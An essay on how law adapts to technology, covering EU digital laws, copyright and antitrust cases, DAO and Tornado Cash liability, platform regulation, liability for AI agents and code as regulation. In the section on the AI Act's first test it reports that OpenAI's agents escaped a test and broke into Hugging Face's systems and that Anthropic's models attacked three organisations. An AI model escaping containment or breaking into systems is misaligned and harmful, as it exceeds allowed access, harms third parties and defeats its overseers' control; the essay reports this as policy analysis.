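Schrepel thinks legislatures should write laws that change in an orderly way, rather than try to make them "future-proof". To see how close the EU has come, he scored eight of its digital laws, all adopted between 2022 and 2024, on 14 features. These features cover what data regulators collect, what sets off a revision, how much a revision can change, and who learns from experience. He published the short version in 2025 and the full study in 2026.

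| Feature | How many of the eight laws have it |
|---|---|
| A duty to collect data on some of the law's effects | about three-quarters |
| A schedule for reviews | nearly all, usually every three to five years |
| Reports in a form that computers can process | two |
| Defined indicators for judging when to revise | two |
| Real-time monitoring | one, for very large platforms |
| A power for anyone but the Commission to start a revision | none |

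The AI Act keeps up with technology better than most laws. The Commission must review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and a board of national representatives can recommend changes. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) lists other ways for regulators to learn, such as regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. But the 2026 amendment gave national authorities a later deadline for setting up their sandboxes.

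Schrepel makes four proposals. Legislatures should separate the principles of a law, which only they can change, from technical details that regulators can update quickly. Firms should continuously send regulators data in a standard format. More people should be able to start a review, for instance a group of member states with at least 35 per cent of the EU's population. A review should also start automatically if a measure such as the number of incidents passes a set level. Finally, each law should have an expert body that records what worked, and another body should look for conflicts between laws.

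These are sensible ideas, but the study measures what the laws contain, not how well they work. A law could have all 14 features and still never change because the people in charge can't agree. The AI Act, by contrast, changed within eight months through the full legislative procedure, which Schrepel says takes years. The Commission's control over revisions is also hard to weaken, since the EU's treaties give it a near monopoly on proposing legislation. Member states could force a review, but the Commission would still decide what to propose. Schrepel also acknowledges that no data stream will show regulators the products that firms never built because of a rule.

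The main objection to rules that change easily is that people need to know what the law requires of them. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system may use it for ten years. If the rules change every year, the hospital can't tell whether the system will stay lawful to use. A regulator who can change rules at will can also favour friends. Changing a rule quickly can also make things worse if the regulator relies on old figures, as the governor with the delay did.

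Schrepel proposes fixing the dates, thresholds and procedures for change in advance. That would prevent arbitrary changes, but a firm that knows when a review will take place still doesn't know what it will have to build afterwards. The European Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to begin when the supporting standards were ready, a trigger much like those Schrepel favours. The EU's final text in 2026 replaced this with fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence*, its statement on the vote, the Council of the EU promised "greater legal certainty". Firms that had already paid to meet the original deadline may have disagreed, since competitors that had done nothing got more time.

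Schrepel (2025), in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, argues that postponing a rigid law leaves it just as rigid. That is true of the Act's outdated parts. But the duties for high-risk AI systems lacked standards, and more time is a reasonable remedy for that.

### What older law already covers

The pacing problem looks smaller if one counts all the law that applies to AI, not only the statutes written for it. A man who clones a woman's voice to trick her parents out of their savings commits fraud, whatever software he uses. A firm that lets a program sign contracts for it will usually have to honour them. These laws apply to conduct, so nobody has to amend them for each new device.

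The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has long criticised the idea that law lags behind technology. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) she separated four problems that a new technology can cause. It may allow new conduct that needs a rule, make it unclear how an existing rule applies, cause an existing rule to cover too much or too little, or leave a rule without a purpose. Many new technologies cause none of these problems. When one does, it helps to identify which problem it is, because a court can settle how an existing rule applies but usually can't create a licensing system.

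A dispute about training data is a good test of whether law is too slow. American copyright law dates mainly from 1976 and allows "fair use" of other people's work. Judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. In August 2024 three authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for copying their books. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A few months later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

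The ruling took ten months. More importantly, the company had downloaded the pirated books in 2021 and 2022, long before any legislature had passed a general law on AI, and it still had to pay. A new statute normally covers only what people do after it takes effect, but a court applies a rule that already existed when the firm acted, so the firm can't escape it by acting before the court rules.

The case also shows the limits of relying on courts. Two days after Alsup, another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case. But he wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works. The two judges had read the same statute and disagreed about the main point. Higher courts can resolve such a conflict, but that takes years, and firms go on training models in the meantime. Courts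 also have to wait for somebody to sue, and that person has to show who caused the harm, which is difficult when many people and programs contributed to it.

Competition law can cover new technology without being amended, but enforcing it can take years. The American government sued Google over its search engine in October 2020 under the Sherman Act of 1890. Almost five years later, in September 2025, the judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini chatbot, a product that didn't exist when the case began.

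The picture of a race also leaves out law's effect on what people build. In 1970 the American Congress told carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90 per cent within five or six years, a standard no mass-produced car could then meet. The industry protested, and the authorities postponed the deadlines more than once. But from 1975 most new American cars had a catalytic converter, which hardly any car had contained before. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties is therefore weak evidence that they have failed. The duties are already having an effect if firms are designing their systems to meet them, but not if firms have stopped preparing because they expect another delay.

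### Faster instruments

A legislature can also leave the details to a body that can act faster. The AI Act doesn't specify how large a model must be to count as general-purpose. The Commission set a figure in guidelines shortly before the duties began. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, it is 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, for models that can generate language. The Commission can revise that figure without the Parliament's approval. It can also change the Act's own threshold for the most advanced models through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a few months.

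Delegation is fast, but the EU's treaties allow it only for the "non-essential elements" of a law. The Commission could move a threshold by itself, but it could not have added the chapter on general-purpose models that way. Delegation therefore works well for gradual change but poorly for the kind of surprise that worries Schrepel most.

American states have moved faster than Congress. In September 2025 California adopted a law on the developers of the largest AI models. It took effect in January 2026, about a year after a state senator introduced the bill. The law requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York followed with its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

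These laws mostly require developers to disclose information, which is easier to agree on than a list of forbidden uses. California can fine a developer at most a million dollars per violation, a small sum for companies with revenues in the tens of billions. Congress can also override state laws, though in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan that would have kept states from regulating AI for ten years.

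A promise is even quicker to make. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord took effect without a vote in Congress. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

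Voluntary commitments can do more when they are attached to a law. More than 180 organisations have signed a European code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Signing is voluntary, but the duty to label is binding, and following the code is a practical way for a firm to show that it complies. A firm that ignores the code still has to satisfy a regulator who can fine it, whereas leaving the White House accord risks some embarrassment.

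The instruments of 2025 and 2026 don't show a simple trade-off between speed and strength. The European ban on sexual deepfakes was quick, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a company as €35 million or up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The ban's narrow aim seems to have mattered more than the procedure. But the Commission's guidelines for applying the ban were still in draft when it took effect, with comments open until January 2027.

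### The first serious test

The Commission used its new powers over general-purpose models quickly. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that it sent providers its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to send them. By then it had harder cases to consider. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests.

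It took days to notice the harm, and the Act already listed loss of control among the risks that providers must address. Enforcement has been slower. The Commission sent both companies questions about the incidents in October. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

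The Act may not apply. It exempts some research, and some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's reply that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market. The exemption makes sense if a model under test stays where its developers put it, much as the 2021 draft made sense if every AI system had one purpose. If the courts side with the companies, the EU will have to amend the Act again, which took eight months last time even though a large majority wanted the change.

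## Whom the law can hold responsible in a network

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the European Commission knew whom to write to, because the agents belonged to a company with offices, lawyers and money. Many harms on a network have no single party who can be held responsible. Suppose a video of a schoolteacher spreads online, and ten thousand people in forty countries each send her one rude message. She can't use her phone and stops sleeping, but one such message is lawful in most of those countries, so hardly any of the senders has broken a law. Few of them know each other, and no court has authority over them all.

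Courts and regulators give orders to persons, which in law include companies and many other organisations as well as people. The law may therefore be unable to respond to a harm because the persons who caused it are beyond its reach, or because none of them did anything unlawful. The early debate about internet law was mostly about the first problem.

### Borders

The American lawyers Johnson and Post argued in *Law And Borders* (1996) that laws based on territory could not govern the internet. A country's law normally applies within its borders because its government has power there, acts there have most of their effects there, the people there have the best claim to make the rules, and travellers who cross the border know that the rules have changed. Johnson and Post thought none of these four reasons held on the internet. A web address doesn't reveal where the machine is, and a message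 costs the same to send across the street or across the world. Officials can inspect only a small fraction of the traffic, and a determined user can make her connection appear to come from another country.

They also saw a problem of too many laws applying to the same website. Minnesota's attorney general claimed the right to regulate a foreign gambling site because people in Minnesota could open it. By the same reasoning, Singapore and Iraq could regulate it too, and every website would have to obey every country's laws at once.

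Johnson and Post proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place with its own law, made by the people who use it and run its systems. Users would know that different rules apply there because they pass through a screen and usually a password to get in. Governments already let churches, clubs and stock exchanges make many of their own rules, and Johnson and Post wanted them to show the internet similar restraint. But they made an exception for rules that harm the vital interests of people who never visit the online space in question. That exception could cover many cases, including that of the schoolteacher, who may never have opened the site where the video spread.

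Jack Goldsmith replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998) that nobody is really in cyberspace. People in one country deal with people in another, as they did by post and telephone, and sometimes cause harm there. Private rules work well for matters the parties can settle between themselves, such as which state's law governs the sale of a computer, but badly for crimes, price-fixing or libel, because the victim never agreed to them.

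Goldsmith answered the problem of too much law by separating the reach a country claims for its law from its power to enforce it. Tobago could pass a law binding the whole world, but the law would matter only to people against whom Tobago could enforce it. In general, a state can enforce its law against people who are in its territory or have assets there, people against whom a foreign court will enforce its judgments, and people whom another country will extradite. Foreign courts often refuse to enforce judgments that offend their own policies, and extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries. Most people who put something online therefore have little to fear from most governments.

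Goldsmith argued that even if a website moves abroad to escape a law, the state can hinder it by acting on people and property at home. It can punish local users, require local internet providers to block the site, or regulate the equipment that receives it. Some people will still get through, but he wrote that "regulation need not be perfect to be effective", as long as it makes the activity burdensome enough.

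### Thirty years of intermediaries

An intermediary is an organization that network traffic, payments or content must pass through, such as an internet provider, a bank, an app store or a company that registers web addresses. Goldsmith's argument depends on enough intermediaries being within a state's reach.

Online gambling, an example Johnson and Post used, became a good test. In 2006 the US Congress barred gambling businesses from accepting payments for unlawful online bets and required banks and card companies to block those payments. PartyGaming, a large poker company based in Gibraltar, stopped taking American players almost at once. Some competitors stayed and found other ways to move money, until prosecutors charged their founders and seized their web addresses in 2011. Americans could still find somewhere to play after that, but it was harder, and they had less reason to expect to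 receive their winnings.

Websites can also tell roughly where their users are. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said this was impossible, but experts told the court that it could identify about 70 per cent of French users from their internet addresses. Streaming services now routinely show different catalogues in different countries.

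Controls on intermediaries can also spread much further than a government intends. In December 1995 Bavarian authorities threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American online service with an office in Germany, over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. According to Goldsmith, CompuServe lacked the technology to block the groups only in Germany, so it blocked them for its customers everywhere. Companies can now avoid this with better filtering, but a company may still apply the strictest country's rule worldwide because doing so is cheaper than keeping several versions.

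Legislatures at first did more to protect intermediaries from liability than to enforce the law through them. Under a 1996 American law, an online service is not the publisher of what its users post, and courts have applied this rule even to services that knew the material was unlawful. A 1998 law protects hosts from copyright liability only if they remove infringing material after a complaint. Christopher Marsden, a scholar of internet law, argues in a book edited by Kevin Werbach (2020) that the internet was never a lawless zone. He describes how these protections weakened, especially in Europe, until platforms often had to remove allegedly illegal material within a day or even an hour.

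Goldsmith was right about how far the law can reach, at least for activities that need banks, large platforms or many ordinary customers. China has maintained working border controls while taking part in world trade, although Johnson and Post thought such controls would fail in any country that wanted to do so. But they were right that people who run online spaces would make most of the rules there. A platform removes far more posts under its own terms than under court orders. Their doubts also still hold for small, determined groups that use no intermediary a court can reach, or that try to build a system that needs none.

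### Groups that vote with tokens

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members make decisions by online vote and use code to carry out many of those decisions. The code runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers each store and extend by common rules. Members usually vote with tokens, so buying more tokens gives a member more votes. Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026), in *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*, stress that anyone can join or leave a DAO and that many members use pseudonyms. A DAO may have no office, no directors and no registration in any country.

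Ooki DAO began as bZeroX, a limited liability company that from 2019 ran software people could use to borrow money and bet on cryptocurrency prices. In August 2021, bZeroX transferred control to the holders of its voting tokens. The software kept working the same way, but its fees now went to the DAO's treasury. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the business beyond the reach of regulators, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023).

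When the CFTC sued the DAO in 2022, Judge William Orrick let the agency notify it by submitting the papers through a chat box on the DAO's website and posting them in its online forum. After hearing objections from four crypto industry groups, Orrick issued an *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause*, requiring the CFTC to deliver the papers to individuals as well or explain why it shouldn't have to.

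Nobody appeared for the DAO, so Orrick had to accept the CFTC's factual claims as true. The law that the CFTC enforces applies to any "person", a term that includes associations. Orrick held that people who vote together to run a trading business form an unincorporated association, as members of a club or informal society do. He concluded that the DAO was therefore a person that could break the law. It also had enough connection with the United States, because token holders had voted there and the founders had promoted the software there.

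In June 2023 Orrick ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and banned it permanently from trading. He also ordered the DAO to close its website, and the CFTC (2023) noted that this requirement extends to any company that hosts the site or registers its address. This is Goldsmith's method again, since a hosting company with an office will probably obey the court even if the DAO ignores it.

The judgment doesn't make any member pay, and closing a website doesn't delete code from a blockchain. It also set a weak precedent because nobody argued the other side. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer who explained that anyone who appeared in court to defend the DAO would have identified herself as a member and might have become liable for its debts. But in a separate order, the CFTC had already held the two founders responsible for the company and, as members,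 for the DAO's debts.

Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, had dissented when the agency brought the case. The CFTC treated people as members if they had voted, so someone who voted once, perhaps for a safety measure, could be liable for everything the DAO did, while a large investor who never voted would not be. Such a rule discourages people from helping to run the organisation.

The court in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* drew this line differently for a much bigger group. Lido pools people's Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, puts it up as a deposit that earns rewards for checking transactions, and keeps 5 per cent of the rewards. According to the complaint, it manages over $30 billion this way and employs more than 70 people. One founder lives in Cyprus and another in the Cocos Islands, and the third's location seems to be unknown. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's voting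 tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued to recover the money because Lido had never registered the tokens as securities. He also sued four American investment firms that had bought large numbers of tokens.

The court let Samuels notify Lido by posting on Lido's forum. According to a proposal published by Goverland, the token holders could lose by default because the DAO had no way of appearing in court. Under the proposal, they would vote to appoint somebody to argue that Lido was not an organisation that anyone could sue, although voting on a common legal defence is itself something organisations do.

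Dolphin, a company, soon appeared in the case and argued that Lido was just software running by itself. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Vince Chhabria (2024) rejected this because Lido kept a treasury, held votes and had hired 70 people. Under California law, two or more people who run a business together for profit form a partnership "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". They need no document, and a company can be a partner.

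Each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts. If a court awarded $10 million against a partnership of five and four of the partners had disappeared, the fifth would have to pay the full amount and then try to recover the others' shares. The claim against the American investors therefore doesn't depend on finding the founders.

Chhabria let the case continue against three of the four firms. Two had advised on Lido's development or said they would take part in governing it, and the third had used its tokens to vote for the sale of more tokens to itself. He dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because the plaintiff alleged little more than that the firm had bought tokens. Under this approach, responsibility depends on whether someone could take a meaningful part in running the business, so a person with a few tokens and no influence is probably not responsible.

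The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* overstates the result. Chhabria decided only that the claims, if true, would be enough to make these firms partners. Law firms were still applying to lead the case in January 2025, according to Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al*. But another federal court in California had reasoned similarly in March 2023, in a suit by customers of Ooki's predecessor over a theft, as Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* explains.

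These rulings give DAOs a strong reason to register. Wyoming has let them become limited liability companies since 2021, which protects members from the group's debts but gives the state a name and an address. Courts can reach unregistered DAOs because people still vote, hire and collect fees. If a group meets the conditions for being an agent, somebody is usually doing something a court can describe. The ten thousand people who wrote to the schoolteacher share no treasury and hold no votes, so these cases would not make them a partnership.

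### Code that nobody can change

Tornado Cash came closer to being only software. It is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where money came from. Many users deposit the same fixed sum, say 10 Ether, and each keep their own secret code. Later, from a new account, a user sends a mathematical proof that she holds the code for one of those deposits, without revealing which. The program checks the proof and pays out 10 Ether. An observer can see every deposit and withdrawal but can't match them.

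Some people use Tornado Cash for ordinary privacy, since anyone can read the payments on a blockchain. Thieves also use it. In August 2022 the US Treasury put it on its sanctions list, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million. The listing made it illegal for Americans to deal with Tornado Cash. GitHub, which hosts software projects, took the code down, and the company behind a popular digital dollar froze money held at the listed addresses.

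Six users of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash sued the Treasury for sanctioning it, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The Treasury had relied on a 1977 law that lets the President block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. In 2020, the developers had given up their power to alter the service's main programs, in a procedure involving over a thousand volunteers. Since then, nobody had been able to change the programs, remove them or stop anyone from using them. The judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner must be able to keep others from using it. The programs were therefore not property, and the Treasury couldn't block them. The judges said that Congress would have to fill any gap in the law.

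The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025, and the programs are still running. This is the clearest case so far of a network falling outside a particular law. But that result depended on the wording of a statute written for bank accounts and cargo, and Congress could change that wording. The court ruling also covered only programs that nobody can alter.

The people who run Ethereum's computers could in principle disable Tornado Cash. In 2016, after a hacker exploited a fault in the code of an early DAO and took a large sum, most of the Ethereum community agreed to change the shared ledger so that the original contributors got their money back. A minority objected and carried on with the old version as a separate currency. Ballandies and colleagues conclude that how unchangeable a blockchain is depends on the community that maintains it. To have Tornado Cash disabled,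 a court would have to compel a large share of the people who run Ethereum's computers, across many countries, and they would resist far more than a single hosting company would.

Prosecutors charged the software's developers instead. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the more serious charges of laundering money and evading sanctions. Storm asked the judge to set the verdict aside. The third developer has not stood trial.

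Punishing authors may deter the next group of developers, but it can't stop code that the authors no longer control. It can also deter people from writing useful software that criminals might misuse. The prosecutors' better argument is that the founders also ran a website through which most people used the code, and held tokens that gained value as use grew. It would rightly be harder to convict a programmer who published the same code and had no further role.

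### Landlords with the same adviser

In the DAO and Tornado Cash cases, somebody had allegedly broken a law, and the difficulty was finding a defendant. The case of RealPage, a Texas company that sells landlords software that recommends rents, raised the problem of acts that look lawful individually. A landlord may lawfully buy advice and follow it.

Competition keeps rents down because each landlord gains by undercutting the others. Suppose a landlord with 100 flats can let 90 of them at $2,000 a month, for a total of $180,000. If she alone cuts the rent to $1,900, she fills 97 flats and earns $184,300. But her competitors then cut their rents too, so each landlord fills 91 flats and earns $172,900, and the tenants pay less. The landlords would all be better off if everyone held out for $2,000, but each would need to trust the others not to cut. An adviser who sees all their books and advises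 all of them can make that trust unnecessary.

The American government and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added several large landlords as defendants. They alleged that landlords gave the company confidential details of their leases, knowing that competitors did the same, and that the software used the pooled data to recommend rents. Some features allegedly made recommendations easier to accept than to reject, and limited rent cuts when the market was weak. RealPage replied that landlords were free to ignore its recommendations and often did.

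The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. The government argued that landlords can make such an agreement through a common adviser, even if they have never spoken to each other. Under this theory, each landlord agrees with RealPage to share data and use the software because the others do too. Courts have long applied similar reasoning to manufacturers who coordinate through a shared distributor.

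No court decided whether the theory fits RealPage, because the government and the company proposed a settlement in November 2025. Under its terms, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and the company may train its models on confidential data only if the data is at least a year old. RealPage must also change the features that discouraged rent cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid the government no fine and did not admit wrongdoing. In a separate suit by tenants, landlords agreed to pay more than $140 million. New York and California passed laws against this kind of shared pricing without waiting for a ruling.

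The settlement deals with pooled confidential data, so it doesn't cover software that works without such data. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had bought the same pricing software. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. In 2020 the Italian economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that two simple learning programs competing in a simulated market can learn by themselves to keep prices high. Each learns that if it cuts its price, the other will respond with low prices for a while. Customers pay more, but the programs exchange no messages, so there may be no agreement for the Sherman Act to forbid. If real markets behave like the simulation, the law will need a rule about prices or pricing software that doesn't depend on finding an agreement.

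### Platforms that answer for the whole

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, to study every year how its design and use may contribute to "systemic risks". These include harm to elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. The company must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and give researchers access to data. These duties apply whether or not any particular post is unlawful or any user is to blame. The European Commission can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

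Under this law, nobody has to track down the ten thousand senders in the schoolteacher's case. The Commission can ask the platform whether it knew that its recommendations tend to direct crowds at individuals, and what it did about that. For example, the platform could have limited how many strangers can write to one person in an hour.

In late 2024 a little-known candidate won the first round of Romania's presidential election, and the country's constitutional court annulled the vote after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. Many of the videos would have been lawful on their own. The European Commission began investigating whether TikTok had dealt properly with the risk to elections.

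The main results of the Commission's investigations up to February 2026 were these:

| Date | Platform | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | TikTok | Permanently withdrew from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos |
| June 2025 | AliExpress | Made binding promises about illegal goods; provisional finding that it had still underestimated the risk |
| December 2025 | X | Fined €120 million |
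| December 2025 | TikTok | Made binding promises about its archive of advertisements |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Provisional finding that its design is addictive |

TikTok's reward scheme is the best example of the law working as intended. The company launched it in France and Spain in April 2024 without first assessing the risk that it would be addictive, particularly for children. The Commission threatened to suspend the scheme, TikTok stopped it within days, and the case was over in 105 days.

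The fine against X, the first under the Act, is less encouraging. It took two years, and X challenged it in court. The Commission fined X because its blue tick misled people about which accounts it had verified, its advertising archive was deficient, and it obstructed researchers. X had breached specific duties that an official can check against a list, not the broader duties to reduce systemic risks. By February 2026 no platform had paid a fine for breaching those broader duties.

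One reason is that nobody can say exactly how much risk is too much. A platform writes its own assessment, holds most of the evidence and can nearly always cite some measure it has taken. To prove that a recommendation system made teenagers unhappy or swung an election, the Commission has to know what would have happened without it. Regulators who can't establish this themselves depend on researchers' access to data, so the breach for which X was fined may matter more than it seems. But a government that can order a platform to reduce vaguely defined risks to public debate can also use that power against its critics.

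The duty also applies only where there is a platform, so it wouldn't cover ten thousand people who found the teacher's address on their own and emailed her.

### When the member is an AI agent

All four approaches ultimately hold people or companies responsible. AI agents make this harder because an agent can take a step that nobody ordered or expected. Lawyers have made three main proposals for handling this.

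The simplest option is to hold the deployer responsible, the person or firm that puts the agent to work. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia called this argument remarkable, rejected it, and in 2024 awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars. A chatbot is less independent than an agent, but the same principle applies easily to agents, because the firm chose to use the software, profits from it, and can test it, insure against its mistakes or switch it off.

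Under ordinary negligence law, a deployer who took reasonable care might owe nothing when an agent does something unforeseeable. Strict liability would make the deployer pay regardless of care. New EU rules make manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, sold from 9 December 2026, so a victim may be able to claim from the company that made an agent as well as from whoever deployed it. Either way, the victim has to find out whose agent it was, which may require some form of identifier.

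The main objection is that many deployers' agents can cause harm together. Suppose ten hospitals use purchasing agents, and all ten react to a rumour of a shortage by ordering three months' supply of a drug. Patients elsewhere go without. Each order was sensible, and no single one would have caused the shortage. Courts have sometimes divided liability in comparable situations. In 1980 California's supreme court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken seek damages from its makers in proportion to their market share, because nobody could tell which company made which pills. But those companies had all allegedly sold a defective product. The hospitals only bought medicine, and making them pay for a shortage would punish conduct that the law otherwise allows.

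Another proposal is to make the agent itself a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea, and the Commission didn't adopt it.

An agent has nothing to lose unless somebody gives it money, so a firm could assign a risky task to an agent with no money and let victims sue the agent. Ooki's founders allegedly hoped for this kind of protection from a DAO, and legal personality for agents would provide it. A legislature could require every agent to carry insurance or hold a minimum sum. The deployer would then pay the premium, and the result would be much like making the deployer liable, with an extra legal person in between.

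An old rule of maritime law gives some support to the idea of suing an AI agent itself. A creditor can sue a ship, and a court can seize and sell it even if nobody can find the owner. This works because a ship is valuable and has to come into port. Some AI agents may come to control substantial sums of cryptocurrency with no identifiable owner, and a similar rule would make sense for them if a court could reach the money. The rule would achieve very little against an agent that a firm rents by the hour and can delete in a second.

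In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars propose a duty that applies before any harm occurs. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break certain important laws, even when the user orders them to. The law would treat an agent as having duties without giving it any rights. They worry that agents could otherwise act as perfectly loyal henchmen. A human employee may refuse to destroy evidence or plant a bomb because she has a conscience or fears prison. Much of law enforcement relies on this reluctance, and would lose that safeguard if agents without it did the work instead.

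Someone has to decide what the law requires in a given case, and even judges disagree, as they did about training AI models on copyrighted books. An agent would be useless if it refused to act whenever the law was uncertain, and unscrupulous if it acted whenever it could find a legal argument for doing so. Laws also differ between countries. Goldsmith imagined an American online bookshop that sells *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to a customer in Singapore, where he supposed the book was illegal. An agent running that shop would need to know where its customer was and whether to respect a law that its owner considers censorship. In a repressive state, a duty to obey the law would require agents to inform on people or censor them.

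O'Keefe and his colleagues would limit the duty to a core of serious and fairly clear laws, which answers much of this. Breaking into another company's computers, as the agents did at Hugging Face, is a crime in nearly every country, and an agent can recognise it as one without subtle legal reasoning. But a narrower core helps less with harm that arises from many lawful acts. Ten purchasing agents that each checked every statute would still place the ten orders that together cause a shortage. To prevent that, somebody has to watch the orders as a whole and have the power to limit them, as a platform must watch its own network under the Digital Services Act. No platform stands between the hospitals and their suppliers, so a legislature would first have to decide who should have that role.

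## What technical controls can do

The drug's suppliers could prevent the hospitals' shortage without a lawsuit if their ordering software limited each hospital to its usual monthly amount. The limit would apply before the shelves were empty, no matter what time a purchasing agent placed an order.

### Code as regulation

Lawyers noticed in the 1990s that software limits do some of what law does. Reidenberg (1997) argued in *Lex Informatica* that a network's design imposes rules on its users, and that policymakers should recognise and encourage such rules. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made the idea famous with the phrase "code is law". Katyal (2022) writes that Reidenberg's theory was the basis for Lessig's book on the subject. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig warned that people who think of liberty only as freedom from government overlook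 regulation by code, which determines how easy it is to keep a secret or censor speech.

An ignition interlock shows how such a control differs from a law. The law against drink-driving punishes a driver afterwards, if the police catch her. An interlock tests her breath and keeps the engine from starting if she has been drinking, even if she is taking an injured child to hospital. She can't appeal to a judge on the spot. In a review of 15 studies published in 2011, Randy Elder and colleagues found that police rearrested drivers with interlocks about two-thirds less often than other convicted drink-drivers, but that the difference disappeared once the device was removed.

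Courts often order drivers to fit interlocks, so here the law works through the technology. In *Regulation by Software*, Grimmelmann (2005) considers this kind of indirect regulation the most urgent part of Lessig's argument. If governments can regulate software, and software can regulate people, then governments can also regulate people through software.

Lessig treated code as a kind of architecture, like a speed bump. Grimmelmann accepts that both work automatically and immediately, but points out that programmers can build almost any rule they can describe precisely, which is impossible with concrete. This makes software more useful than a speed bump but more fragile, since a tiny error can break a working program.

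Software also needs exact rules. A judge can decide whether a teacher's clip from a copyrighted film is fair use, but copy protection on a disc can't, so it blocks the teacher and the pirate alike. People can often ignore a legal rule if nobody minds, because the courts act only when somebody complains, but software applies its rule every time. The people it affects may not be able to find out what the rule is.

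Grimmelmann expected software to suit online auctions and electronic stock exchanges, because their rules are simple and everyone understands them. He was right about the exchanges' own rules, such as matching the highest bid with the lowest offer. Five years later, however, a crash showed that many trading programs, each following its own rules, can disrupt the market they share.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

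On that afternoon American share prices, already down for the day, fell by another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reconstructs the crash in detail. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises American share trading, as the CFTC supervises derivatives.)

Worries about European government debt had been pushing prices down all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The manager used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

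Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long. They soon had more contracts than they wanted and began selling too. The price fell about 3 per cent between 2:41 and 2:44. In much of the trading, firms were now repeatedly reselling the same contracts, but the selling program counted all of it as volume and sold faster.

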